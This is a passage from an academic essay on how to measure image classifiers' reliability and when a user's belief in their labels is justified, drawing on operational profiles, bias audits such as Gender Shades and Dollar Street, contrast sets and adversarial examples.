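Graham (2012) allows that trial-and-error learning can create functions. For example, a four-year-old who learns to tie his shoes varies his movements, gets better or worse results, and ends up with lasting changes in his nervous system. Training a classifier looks similar because it also works by repeated correction, so Buijsman thinks Graham's account covers classifiers.

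Graham later added a requirement that a function benefit the system, which makes this less clear. He added it because of clay crystals that build dams in streams. The crystals persist because the dams stop the water from washing them away, but dam-building isn't their purpose, since nothing is good or bad for a crystal. Nothing seems to be good or bad for an image classifier either, and if its labels benefit anyone, they benefit people.

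One could instead treat the hospital or company as the system and the classifier as part of it. The hospital keeps the classifier because correct labels help its patients, and this feedback gives the classifier a function. Its normal circumstances would then include those in which it proved useful after training. A user who never learns whether the labels are correct can't supply that feedback, but someone else in the organization might.

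### Four ways to say what is normal

Buijsman objects to defining "normal" as "like the training data" because developers easily overlook perfectly normal cases. For example, their photographs of stop signs may include none with tape on them. He thinks the fault then lies with the data, not with the people who use the system where such signs exist. The best reply is that if engineers continue to correct the system after training, when it misreads signs on real streets, those streets become part of its normal circumstances. This doesn't help with a system that nobody corrects. Defining "normal" by the training data does have one practical advantage, since an ordinary test score measures accuracy over roughly that range.

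Buijsman thinks designers' intentions vary too much to set the range. Ambitious designers may intend a system for far more than it can do, and modest ones for much less. His example of the latter is GPT-3, a text-generating system that handled many tasks its designers hadn't expected. He says people could surely be justified in using it for those tasks.

A written design plan would change less easily than a designer's private hopes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*, Alvin Plantinga models a design plan as a set of triples, each consisting of a circumstance, a response and a purpose. One triple for a car's vision system might be a stop sign in daylight, the output "stop sign", and warning the driver. Designers can write such a plan before anyone tests the system, which meets Buijsman's requirement that success not determine the range. Graham notes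 that an invention can have a function by design without ever fulfilling it, so a plan may well include circumstances in which the system always fails.

The intended use can vary while everything else stays the same. Suppose two companies sell the same classifier, which classifies 98% of daylight photographs and 70% of night photographs correctly. One company sells it for daylight only, and the other for day and night in equal measure. Over the intended uses, its reliability is 98% for the first company's customers and 84% for the second's. Two customers with the same daylight photograph would therefore get different verdicts because the companies sold the classifier for different uses. Intended use is a sensible standard for holding a company to its promises, but a strange one for deciding whether someone's belief is justified.

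Buijsman thinks the ordinary sense of "normal" fails because a classifier can be accurate for only some of the cases that are normal in that sense, as face classifiers are for some groups of people. Such a system does badly over all normal faces, yet he thinks a user is justified when the hidden face belongs to a group for which it is accurate. Graham can reply that he never relied on the ordinary sense. In his sense, the classifier's normal circumstances are faces from those groups, because most of the feedback that shaped it came from them. But this reply relies on the training data again, so it faces the same objection. It also gives Graham the opposite problem, because users would be justified even when the face belongs to another group.

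Buijsman makes the same complaint about counting the inputs that a system could easily receive. If people use the face classifier on a whole population, it could easily receive any face in that population. A defender of this approach can narrow the range to the inputs that one user, in one place, could easily receive. A doctor at a hospital with few SARS patients then gets a different range from a doctor at a hospital with many, a difference that similarity alone couldn't produce. Mixed use is still a problem, as it was for counting every actual use.

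### Reliability under stated conditions

Engineers commonly define reliability in measurable terms, as how well a product performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period. ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, has a similar definition. By such a definition, a failure outside the specified conditions doesn't show that the product is unreliable.

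A list of conditions doesn't determine a success rate, because it leaves open how often each condition occurs. That information comes from the operational profile, the probabilities with which different inputs occur in actual use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, use it to define the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input:

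λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the classifier mislabels input x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in the operational profile. Reliability in use is 1 − λ.

An ordinary test score estimates the same quantity if the test images are a random sample from the operational profile. Often they aren't, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of images of each kind so that the classifier learns them all. Suppose a test set contains 500 images of cats and 500 of foxes. A classifier that correctly classifies 99% of the cat images and 60% of the fox images scores 79.5%. In a garden where 99 of every 100 animals are cats, it would be right 98.6% of the time.

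### Adding up errors cell by cell

Showing that errors are rare would require testing a very large number of random images from the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a five-step method that combines the profile with tests of how the classifier handles small changes to an input.

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. This relies on a finding by Yang and colleagues about the image collections they studied. Images with different correct labels were at least a distance 2r apart, with r about three to seven times the size of the changes that robustness studies usually test.
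2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell occur. Zhao and colleagues place a smooth bump of probability on every image in a sample from actual use and add up the bumps. The images don't need labels for this.
3. Find the correct label for each cell. If the labelled images in a cell agree, take their label. If there are none, run the classifier on random inputs from the cell and take its most frequent output. If the labels conflict, assume that the classifier gets the whole cell wrong.
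4. Run the classifier on many inputs from each cell i and record the share λᵢ that it gets wrong.
5. Multiply each cell's error rate by the share Opᵢ of inputs that fall in it, and add the results: λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

The third step matters because stable outputs can still be wrong, as Zhao and colleagues illustrate with a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input.

The table applies the last step to three invented cells at two sites. Real cells would be far smaller than these.

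| Cell | Error rate | Share of inputs at site 1 | Adds to λ | Share of inputs at site 2 | Adds to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs in daylight | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Dogs at dusk | 10% | 9% | 0.9% | 30% | 3% |
| Dogs at night | 80% | 1% | 0.8% | 20% | 16% |
| All | | 100% | 2.6% | 100% | 19.5% |

The classifier and its error rate in each cell are the same at both sites. A plain average of the three error rates would be about 30%, which is wrong for both sites.

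Zhao and colleagues also calculate an upper bound, λ + 1.96√V for 97.5% confidence, where V is the variance of the estimate. With 1,000 sampled inputs per cell and exactly known shares, the bound for site 1 is about 3.2%. If the assumed shares are wrong, however, λ can be well above this bound. For example, it would be about 4.2% if night photographs actually made up 3% of the inputs there and daylight ones 88%. Misjudging the share of a rare cell with a high error rate can therefore cause a serious underestimate, and testers have the least data about rare inputs.

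Each cell groups inputs that are similar enough to share a label, and its weight comes from how people use the classifier. The same numbers can also give a local success rate of the kind Buijsman wants. Suppose the user's picture shows a dog at dusk, and we count dusk and night photographs as similar to it but not daylight ones. The error rate over that range is (0.9 + 0.8) ÷ (9 + 1), or 17%, at site 1 and 19 ÷ 50, or 38%, at site 2. Similarity determines which cells to include, and weighting those cells by use settles how to weight the countless possible images near the user's own. Buijsman would have to give up his claim that the measure ignores how people use the process, but that seems worthwhile given his trouble with the two hospitals.

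### How well the method works

Zhao and colleagues first tried the method on a made-up problem in which each input is a point in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated an error rate of 0.49%, although the classifier had got 1.8% of the test points wrong. They take the low error rates within cells as a sign that the classifier is robust. But the method assumes that the data come from the operational profile, so the test score and the weighted sum should estimate the same quantity. The third step may explain part of the gap. When a cell contains no labelled points, the method treats the classifier's own output as the correct label, so a cell that the classifier always gets wrong is counted as error-free. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if there are regions where the classifier does worse than random guessing.

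Their upper bound also looks too tight. They report a bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, and a variance of 0.000004. By their formula, that variance would give a bound of about 0.88%, unless 0.000004 is really a standard deviation.

Photographs are much harder, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, splitting each pixel's range in half gives about 10^236 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a network that compresses each image to a few numbers, divided the compressed space into cells, and tested only the cells where images occur most often.

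| | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Cells tested | 170,000 | 23,000 |
| Error on the ordinary test set | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| Average error over the cells | 10.7% | 23.8% |
| Error weighted by frequency | 3.7% | 23.4% |

The ordinary test score is now the more favorable figure, by a factor of nearly three for the photographs. Weighting by frequency made a large difference for the digits and almost none for the photographs. These results have no confidence bounds, so it is hard to say how far to trust them. The photographs took about 43 hours of computing, at 6.74 seconds per cell.

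If the tested cells cover 99% of the inputs in use, a cautious tester can assume that the classifier gets all the others wrong, which adds one percentage point to the estimated error rate λ. She can never show an error rate below 1% this way, however good the classifier is. To lower that limit, she has to test more cells.

Testers can also use the profile to decide where to search for failures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that testers waste effort on adversarial examples that are unrealistic or that users will rarely encounter. They propose looking for "operational" examples, which are relatively likely to occur in use. That likelihood depends partly on whether attackers supply some of the inputs.

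### When conditions change

An operational profile describes one pattern of use, but patterns of use change. Under Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote's definition of robustness, which Grote and colleagues adopt, a classifier has to stay accurate only under changes that people can reasonably expect where they use it. How much accuracy it may lose depends on how serious errors are. A fall from 95% to 90% might be acceptable in an app that sorts holiday photographs but unacceptable in one that looks for tumours.

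Reasonable expectation sets the range here much as plausibility does for Buijsman. A hospital can expect to replace its x-ray machine one day, so a classifier that fails on images from new machines isn't robust there. The hospital could hardly have expected the particular changes that Covid-19 brought.

Using a model can alter the conditions it works in. Freiesleben and Grote call this performativity and list it among the threats to robustness. If a hospital's classifier made x-rays quicker to read, doctors might start to x-ray patients with milder symptoms, and a profile measured before the hospital bought the classifier would be out of date.

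### Who is using the classifier, and for what

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the normal conditions should cover the person who reads the output as well as the images. Their example is a rescue robot that searches places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. When its screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced police officer may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one reader and an unreliable process for another.

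Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are correct. An operator who believes all of them is right 90% of the time. A trained operator who recognizes and ignores eight of the ten wrong outputs believes the other 92, of which 90 are correct, and so is right about 98% of the time. Buijsman avoids this complication by describing a user who sees only a label and always believes it. Her reliability is the same as the classifier's, but many real users have more information than the label.

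A test of the whole arrangement has to include its users. Ratti and Zuchowski describe such a trial, in breast cancer screening, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* Researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their scans read either by two people or by one person working with a classifier. In the initial results, the two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and the staff reading the second group's scans had much less work. Such a trial doesn't need a separate estimate of the operational profile, because the scans arrive in the proportions the clinic sees. But it averages over everyone in the screening programme, so it may provide little information about an unusual patient.

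Schmidt and Blatt also think that a process needs a higher success rate to count as reliable when more is at stake. They use a familiar example in which someone decides on a Friday to wait until Saturday to go to the bank, because she remembers that it opens on Saturdays. Many people would say that she knows the bank will be open if being wrong means a small fine, but would want her to check if it means disaster. By the same reasoning, an error rate of 2.6% might be low enough for identifying dogs but far too high for the rescue robot's map of radiation.

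Philosophers disagree about such cases. Someone who thinks that justification depends only on evidence or truth can keep the threshold fixed and say that high stakes change what a person should do, but not what she is justified in believing. The officer might then justifiably believe that a room is free of radiation and still be wrong to walk in without checking. On both views, he should check first. The views differ about Buijsman's user, who has a belief but no decision to make. If stakes affect justification, whether she is justified depends on what she, or someone else, will do with the label.

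Users usually can't work out whether a system is reliable in its normal or intended use, since they know neither its error rates nor how often different inputs occur. Goldman would say that a user's belief can be justified anyway. Schmidt and Blatt accept this for justification in his sense, but add that people need reasons to think the process is reliable if they are to act on such beliefs responsibly. For most users, those reasons have to come from certifiers, independent institutions that test systems against recognized standards. Certifiers in turn need developers to give them what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, how they interact, the problems the developers foresee in particular uses, and what they have done about them. The robot's map, for instance, shows radiation from solid objects but can miss other sources, so a certifier should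 check that officers learn this in training.

### What law and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act follows the designers' intentions more closely than any philosopher considered here. Its requirements for high-risk systems depend on their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions the provider specifies. Once its duties apply, Article 15 will require these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lives. The article sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, but providers will have to state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. It also covers resilience to faults in the system or its surroundings and to attacks, including adversarial examples.

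Providers could make a weak system look reliable by defining its intended use narrowly. The Act limits this somewhat by requiring them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well. For example, the provider of a classifier intended for daylight would have to consider customers who are likely to use it after dark.

Makers of self-driving vehicles specify the conditions of use in more detail. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to define an operational design domain, which covers the road types, weather, times of day and other conditions in which the product is meant to operate. A user can tell from this domain whether her case falls inside it, but not how often each condition occurs. Suppose a vision system is right 98% of the time by day and 70% by night, and its domain includes both. It is right 95% of the time in a city where 90% of the driving happens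 by day, but only 84% of the time in a city where half of it does. A declared accuracy of 95% would therefore be misleading in the second city, even though driving there lies within the domain.

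## Soap bottles, soap bars and other near misses

Buijsman applies his two restrictions, similar inputs and similar content, to soap. He says that image classifiers recognize soap in a bottle but not a bar of soap. Because a bar doesn't look much like a bottle, pictures of bars don't count when judging a system's reliability on a picture of a bottle, and the system can be reliable for one and unreliable for the other. If a user can't see the picture and reads the output "soap", her belief is justified if the picture shows a bottle but unjustified if it shows a bar, even though it is true in both cases.

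### What the soap photographs show

As evidence, Buijsman cites a test on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from around the world. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used 20,455 of these photographs, in 117 categories, from 264 homes in 54 countries. They tested five commercial services (from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM) and a network trained on public data. For each photograph, human annotators judged whether any of a system's top five labels matched the correct one.

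Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about ten percentage points lower for homes with a monthly income under $50 than for homes with more than $3,500. It was about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Income and country are correlated, so the researchers also looked at 2,221 photographs from India alone, and accuracy still rose with income.

The evidence about bottles and bars is much thinner, consisting of two photographs that DeVries and colleagues print as an illustration. One shows soap in a Nepali home with an income of $288 a month, and all six systems gave it food labels such as "cheese" and "bread". The other shows soap in a British home with an income of $1,890. Of the five commercial services, only IBM's listed "soap dispenser", fifth after "gas tank", "storage tank", "toiletry" and "dispenser". The other four gave labels such as "sink" and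 "bathroom accessory". If IBM's labels are in order of rank, a user who saw only the top one would have seen "gas tank".

The photographs don't show that classifiers reliably recognize bottled soap, and the study doesn't report separate accuracies for bottles and bars. DeVries and colleagues think that differences in appearance within a category, as with dish soap, explain much of the accuracy gap between income levels, but they base this on looking at examples and didn't measure it.

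Buijsman's argument requires only that a classifier have very different success rates on some pair of visibly different kinds of object, and the income gap makes it likely that such pairs exist. The ten-point difference may even understate how much the success rates within these pairs differ, because rich and poor households also own many things that look the same, which reduces the average difference.

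### Newer models on household photographs

The income gap persists in later models. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, on a larger version of Dollar Street with 38,479 images from 63 countries. For each of 270 topics, such as "bed", they ranked all the images by CLIP's score for the topic's name. If N images belonged to the topic, they counted how many of the top N were correct. CLIP found a larger share of the images from richer homes than of those from poorer homes.

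They then replaced each name with a description of what the object does, such as "object that provides a place to sleep". The gap between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for a newer model, SigLIP 2. But CLIP found fewer of the right images overall. For example, it returned pictures of dishes and cutlery when given a description of something that cleans dishes.

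*STAMP* (2026) presents a method to predict how well a model will do on unfamiliar kinds of data. On 1,600 Dollar Street images, the models it rated highest were more accurate for every income group, but the gain in percentage points was larger for richer homes. A model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, already predicted its rank on Dollar Street well (the rank correlation was 0.902, where 1 would mean identical rankings). A buyer who chooses the model with the best ImageNet score will therefore probably get one of the better models for poor homes too, but it may still be less accurate there than in rich homes.

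To apply Buijsman's input condition to such photographs, someone has to say how they differ in appearance. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical images of the same kind of object and recorded differences in factors such as pose, size, style and whether something hid part of the object. This avoids the problems of pixel distances, but it measures distance from a typical picture. Buijsman's condition requires the distance from the user's own picture, and two pictures can both be unusual without resembling each other.

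### Gender classification

The evidence for Buijsman's other example, gender classification from faces, is much better because researchers measured accuracy for each group separately. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They grouped the faces by skin type, on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and by perceived gender, because the systems offered only the labels "male" and "female". The table gives the percentage of each group that each system misclassified.

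| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the photographs but accounted for more than 60% of each system's errors. Poor image quality doesn't fully explain this. The South African photographs were consistent in pose and lighting, yet Microsoft's system still misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them, and it made no other errors on those photographs.

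Buijsman's summary of these results is slightly inaccurate. Face++ did best on darker-skinned men, but he describes accuracy as highest for white men, a little lower for white women and much lower for everyone else. He also calls the lowest accuracy, 65.3%, close to chance, although guessing between two labels would give 50%.

He attributes the systems' success with white men to their training data, so he counts it as non-accidental. The companies didn't say what data they used. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two public face collections, which makes his explanation plausible. But it doesn't obviously account for how well Face++ did on darker-skinned men.

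Within seven months of the audit, the companies had released new versions whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. On Buijsman's view, a user's belief about the same photograph could therefore have been unjustified before the update and justified after it. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini 2019) also tested systems from two companies that the first audit hadn't covered. Amazon's system misclassified 8.66% of all faces but 31.37% of darker-skinned women's faces, and Kairos's misclassified 6.60% and 22.50%.

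Visible differences other than skin type and gender also matter. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports tests of three gender classifiers on artificially generated faces. On one set, DeepFace correctly labelled 68.7% of the "happy" women's faces but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. InsightFace got 84.8% and 28.5% right. These figures may not carry over to photographs of real people. If they do, a range of inputs that contained all women of a given skin type would still be too wide for judging a classifier's reliability on a picture of an unhappy woman.

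### An example with 1,000 photographs

Since nobody seems to have published the figures for soap that Buijsman needs, an invented example has to serve. Suppose a tester runs a classifier on 1,000 photographs with these results:

| Photographs | Number | Output "soap" | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap bottles | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Soap bars | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Shampoo bottles | 100 | 10 | 90 |
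| Other objects | 700 | 0 | 680 |
| All | 1,000 | 125 | 885 |

The classifier outputs "food" for the other 80 bars. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%, mostly because of the 700 other objects, which are weak evidence of how well it recognizes soap.

We can calculate three more useful ratios. Precision is the share of "soap" outputs that are correct. Recall is the share of soap pictures that the classifier labels "soap". Buijsman's content condition counts every picture that shows soap or that the classifier labels "soap", so both false positives (shampoo labelled "soap") and misses (soap labelled something else) lower his ratio.

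| Ratio | All photographs | Similar to a soap bottle | Similar to a soap bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 115 of 125 (92%) | 95 of 105 (90.5%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Recall | 115 of 200 (57.5%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Buijsman's ratio | 115 of 210 (54.8%) | 95 of 110 (86.4%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Buijsman's restriction to similar inputs does what he wants. It gives a user with a picture of a bottle a ratio of 86.4%, and a user with a picture of a bar a ratio of 20%. Without the restriction, the first user's ratio would be 54.8%, because bars that look nothing like her picture would also count.

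Whether 86.4% is enough depends partly on what counts as similar content. If justification requires 90%, even the user with the bottle is below the threshold. But "shampoo" is arguably similar in content to "soap". If it is, her range includes all 100 shampoo bottles, 90 of which the classifier labelled correctly. Her ratio then rises to 185 of 200, or 92.5%, and her belief is justified.

### Should misses count?

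The last column of the table shows a problem for Buijsman. The classifier is always right when it outputs "soap" for something that looks like a bar, yet his ratio for this case is only 20%. By his measure, the classifier is more reliable on bottles, which it sometimes confuses with shampoo. Ranking the two cases by precision would reverse the order.

This happens because his ratio combines precision and recall. If B is his ratio, then

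1/B = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1.

Neither precision nor recall can exceed 1, so B is never higher than the lower of the two. For the bar, precision is 1, so B equals recall. Enough misses will make a positive output count as unreliable, however trustworthy it is.

One reason to count misses is that the user believes whatever label appears, not just "soap". When she has a picture of a bar, this practice gives her a false belief 80 times out of 100, usually that the picture shows food, so it is fair to call the practice unreliable for bars. She may also take the absence of "soap" to mean that the picture contains no soap. She would then be right about 790 of the 875 pictures with other labels, but wrong about the 85 that do show soap.

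Misses can also be evidence that the correct outputs are lucky. The classifier may have recognized those 20 bars and not the others because the 20 were lying next to a sink, in which case it might also output "soap" for a piece of cheese there. A tester who suspects this should photograph cheese next to sinks, and any false outputs will lower precision. The misses are only a reason to run that test. They also leave fewer "soap" outputs to check. A label that was wrong 14% of the time would still be right 20 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 20 correct outputs don't establish that precision is 100%.

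The argument against counting misses is the same as in the hammer example, where misses led nobody to believe falsely that there was a hammer. When the classifier labels a bar of soap "food", it misleads only the person who reads that label, and the error already counts against "food".

In a real case, the gender classifier Face++ failed to output "female" for 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Yet when it did output "female" for a darker-skinned face, it was right 98.8% of the time, because it hardly ever gave that label to a man. (Buolamwini and Gebru's table lists the 98.8% as a true positive rate, but the numbers of people in each group show that it is precision.) The women it missed were all labeled "male", and that label was right for only 76.6% of the darker-skinned faces that got it. So users had good reason to doubt the output "male" but very little reason to doubt "female". Buijsman's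 ratio for "female" on these faces is about 65%, which suggests instead that "female" was the output to doubt.

Because Buijsman's ratio counts misses, it can also fall when a classifier becomes more cautious. Suppose the developers make the classifier output "soap" only when it is very confident, and otherwise give no label. It now outputs "soap" for 70 of the 100 soap bottles and none of the shampoo bottles. Near a soap bottle, precision rises from 90.5% to 100%, but Buijsman's ratio falls from 86.4% to 70%. A user's belief that there is soap is now more likely to be true but, on his view, less justified.

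This seems a good reason to reject the combined ratio for a belief that someone has already formed from a positive output. Recall remains the right measure for other questions, such as whether to buy the classifier to help blind people find soap. Buijsman might also value recall because, unlike precision, it doesn't depend on how common the target is, as with the Covid detector in the two hospitals. In a shop with ten shampoo bottles for every soap bottle, the same classifier's precision near a soap bottle would be only about 49%. Anyone who prefers precision has to specify which mixture of pictures to use, and similarity alone doesn't determine it.

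### Groups that flatter a system

If a company may measure reliability over soap bottles alone, it might also choose soap bottles with white pumps on tiled sinks because its classifier happens to do well on them. When groups are this narrow, it is easy to find one where the classifier scores well by chance. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time and a company divides its test pictures at random into 100 groups of ten. The classifier's chance of getting all ten pictures in a group right is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so about 11 groups will have perfect scores.

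Buijsman forbids choosing the range of inputs by where the classifier succeeds, and requires the range to be reasonably large. The ban is difficult to enforce, because a company can look at the results first and then describe the successful cases by their appearance. Suppose the 20 bars that the classifier recognized were all in wrappers. Wrapped bars are a natural group and do look different from bare ones, so the company could claim that the classifier is reliable on wrapped bars. The claim might be true, but the company would have to test it on new photographs of wrapped bars, because the pictures it used to pick the group can't also confirm the claim.

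Auditors can also fix the groups before testing. Buolamwini and Gebru defined theirs by skin type and gender, without reference to any system's errors. Their results show that smaller groups can expose failures as well as hide them. Microsoft's system misclassified 10.7% of women overall, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women and 1.7% of lighter-skinned women. Groups fixed in advance can still be too small. The South African photographs included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and a system that misclassified 10% of such women would have about a 6% chance of making no errors on 27.

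### What "soap" covers

A critic might say that anyone who can recognize soap can recognize bars of it, so the classifier recognizes only soap bottles, not soap. But the user believes that the picture contains *soap*. Why should the ability to recognize soap bottles justify a belief about soap in general?

One answer to the critic is that a belief about a particular picture doesn't require the ability to recognize every kind of soap. A person who has only ever seen liquid soap can see that a bottle in front of her contains soap. The objection is stronger against a general claim such as "this classifier recognizes soap". Buijsman's input condition allows that claim only with the addition "when it looks like this".

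The way people define labels also affects which answers count as errors. A table in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) matches ImageNet's "soap dispenser" category to two Dollar Street categories, "soap for hands and body" and "dish-washing soap". Under that matching, the right answer for a bar of soap is "soap dispenser", even though a bar is not a dispenser. A classifier that had learned exactly what soap dispensers look like would therefore be marked wrong on every bar.

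Dollar Street's labels sometimes describe what people use an object for. DeVries and colleagues note that "refrigerator" can refer to pots that keep things cool. Nwatu and colleagues reproduce a photograph from Malawi in which the "toothpaste" is charcoal. With help from a language model, they found that on average about 38% of the images in a topic didn't match the topic's name. Part of the measured income gap may therefore come from classifiers correctly describing objects that don't match their labels. This can't explain the Nepali soap, because "cheese" is not a correct description of it.

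Renaming the output can change the ratios without changing the classifier. Suppose the developers of the invented classifier replace "soap" with "bottle of soap", and we count only that exact content as similar. The 20 bars that received the old label are now errors, while the other 80 no longer count as misses. Precision over all the photographs falls from 92% to 95 of 125, or 76%. Buijsman's ratio rises from 54.8% to 95 of 130, or 73%. By his measure, the more specific belief is better supported than the more general one, even though every picture of a bottle of soap is also a picture of soap. This hard-to-accept result comes entirely from counting the missed bars.

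### When the user cannot tell which case is hers

The user can't see her picture, so she doesn't know whether it shows a bottle or a bar. A reliabilist like Goldman would accept that, but Buijsman's verdicts on the soap are stranger than the usual cases of this sort. Two users get the same correct label from the same system, and the belief that counts as unjustified is about the kind of picture for which that label is never wrong.

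The local ratios also don't help her decide how far to trust the screen. If she knows the figures in the table and thinks her picture is typical of the 1,000, then once "soap" appears, the chance that the picture shows a soap bottle is 95 in 125, or 76%. The chance of a bar is 16%, and of shampoo 8%. So she should be about 92% confident that the picture shows soap, which is the overall precision. If she learns that the picture comes from a bathroom with many shampoo bottles, she should be less confident.

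Buijsman can reply that he is asking what makes her belief justified, and that how confident she should be is a separate question. But the answers should still be connected. When she learns that her picture shows something shaped like a bar, she should become more confident in the label if we go by precision, even though her belief was unjustified all along by Buijsman's ratio.

### Small changes that alter the right answer

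Near misses include pictures that look different but have the same correct label, such as a soap bottle and a soap bar, and pictures that look alike but have different correct labels, such as a soap bottle and a shampoo bottle of the same shape. A classifier that labeled every picture "soap" would have perfect recall on soap bottles and bars, so only pictures of other things would show its errors.

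Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned this idea into a method of testing. Experts take an ordinary test example and make small changes that usually alter the right answer. In their notation, a contrast set around an example x is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where y′ is the correct answer for the changed example x′, d is a measure of distance and ε is a limit on it. This is close to Buijsman's range of similar inputs. They didn't try to find a formula for d, and relied on experts to judge which examples were similar but different in a meaningful way. They also advised against looking at a model's outputs while making the changes, since that would bias the set towards one model's peculiarities.

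Nine of their ten test collections contained only text. In the tenth, a model had to judge whether a sentence was true of a pair of images. For example, one sentence says that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one image. The experts could replace "two" with "three", or keep the sentence and swap one image for a similar one from the web. A leading model at the time got 76.4% of the original examples right but only 61.1% of the changed ones.

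The model got every example right in 30.1% of the sets. A typical set contained the original and two changed examples. If errors were independent, a model with 76.4% accuracy on originals and 61.1% on changed examples would get all three right about 29% of the time (0.764 × 0.611 × 0.611). The 30.1% figure therefore shows little beyond the fall in accuracy.

To check whether the changed examples were simply harder, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the text collections, with nobody answering examples they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. They report no such comparison for the images, so part of the 15-point fall there may reflect harder examples.

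For the soap classifier, a tester could pair each soap bottle with a shampoo bottle of the same shape, and each soap bar with a similar block of cheese. With the invented figures, the classifier would get both bottles right in 85 to 90 of 100 pairs, depending on whether its errors fell in the same pairs. It could get both the bar and the cheese right in at most 20. The bottle pairs test whether the classifier's "soap" label means more than "bottle in a bathroom", which soap bottles alone can't test.

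Such a score doesn't measure how often a user who believes the classifier will be right, because the tester chose how many near misses to include. A real bathroom might contain one shampoo bottle for each soap bottle, or ten. Gardner and colleagues also say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. These sets can reveal that a model goes wrong near an example, but a perfect score doesn't prove that the model is right throughout that area, because nobody can label every input in it.

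Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. An attacker changes the input so that the model's answer changes while the right answer stays the same. A classifier can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, one that ignored small details would resist many attacks but confuse soap with shampoo. Reading the tiny print on every bottle could let it tell them apart, but might also make it easy to mislead with a few altered pixels.

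## When adversarial failures make a classifier unreliable

Buijsman gives adversarial images as one reason not to count every possible input. But an adversarial image is usually much closer to its original photograph than any other photograph is. If the range of evaluation consists of the inputs most similar to the user's picture, slightly altered versions of that picture are the first to be included. Limiting the range in this way therefore keeps some of the adversarial images that were given as a reason to limit it.

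Buijsman accepts this. He says that adversarial cases naturally fall within the range, and that it seems fair to call a classifier unreliable if it is wrong in too many plausible cases. Everything then depends on "too many" and "plausible". If an attacker can fool a classifier on almost any picture, and that counts as too many, hardly any of its users has a justified belief and the smaller range has achieved nothing. He could mean at least four things:

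- A failure exists somewhere near the user's picture.
- Failures make up a large share of the pictures near hers.
- Failures are common among the pictures that people actually submit.
- Someone who wanted the classifier to fail could make it fail.

An image classifier that has a failure near almost every picture usually has few failures near each one, for geometric reasons.

### Random changes and chosen changes

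Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of an image's 150,528 values by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs "dog" if the total is above a threshold. The images exactly at the threshold form a flat boundary. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the user's picture is at a straight-line distance of 0.5 from the boundary.

If a picture is 0.5 from the boundary, a change of length 1 aimed straight at the boundary takes it 0.5 past and flips the label. When the weights are all about the same size, this change alters each of the picture's 150,528 values by about 0.0026, less than one of the 256 brightness steps. For a random change of the same length, only the part that points at the boundary matters. That part has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, so flipping the label would take a draw 194 standard deviations from average, which will never happen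 in practice. A random change long enough to typically move the picture 0.5 in that direction would have to alter each value by about half its full range, which would leave little of the photograph.

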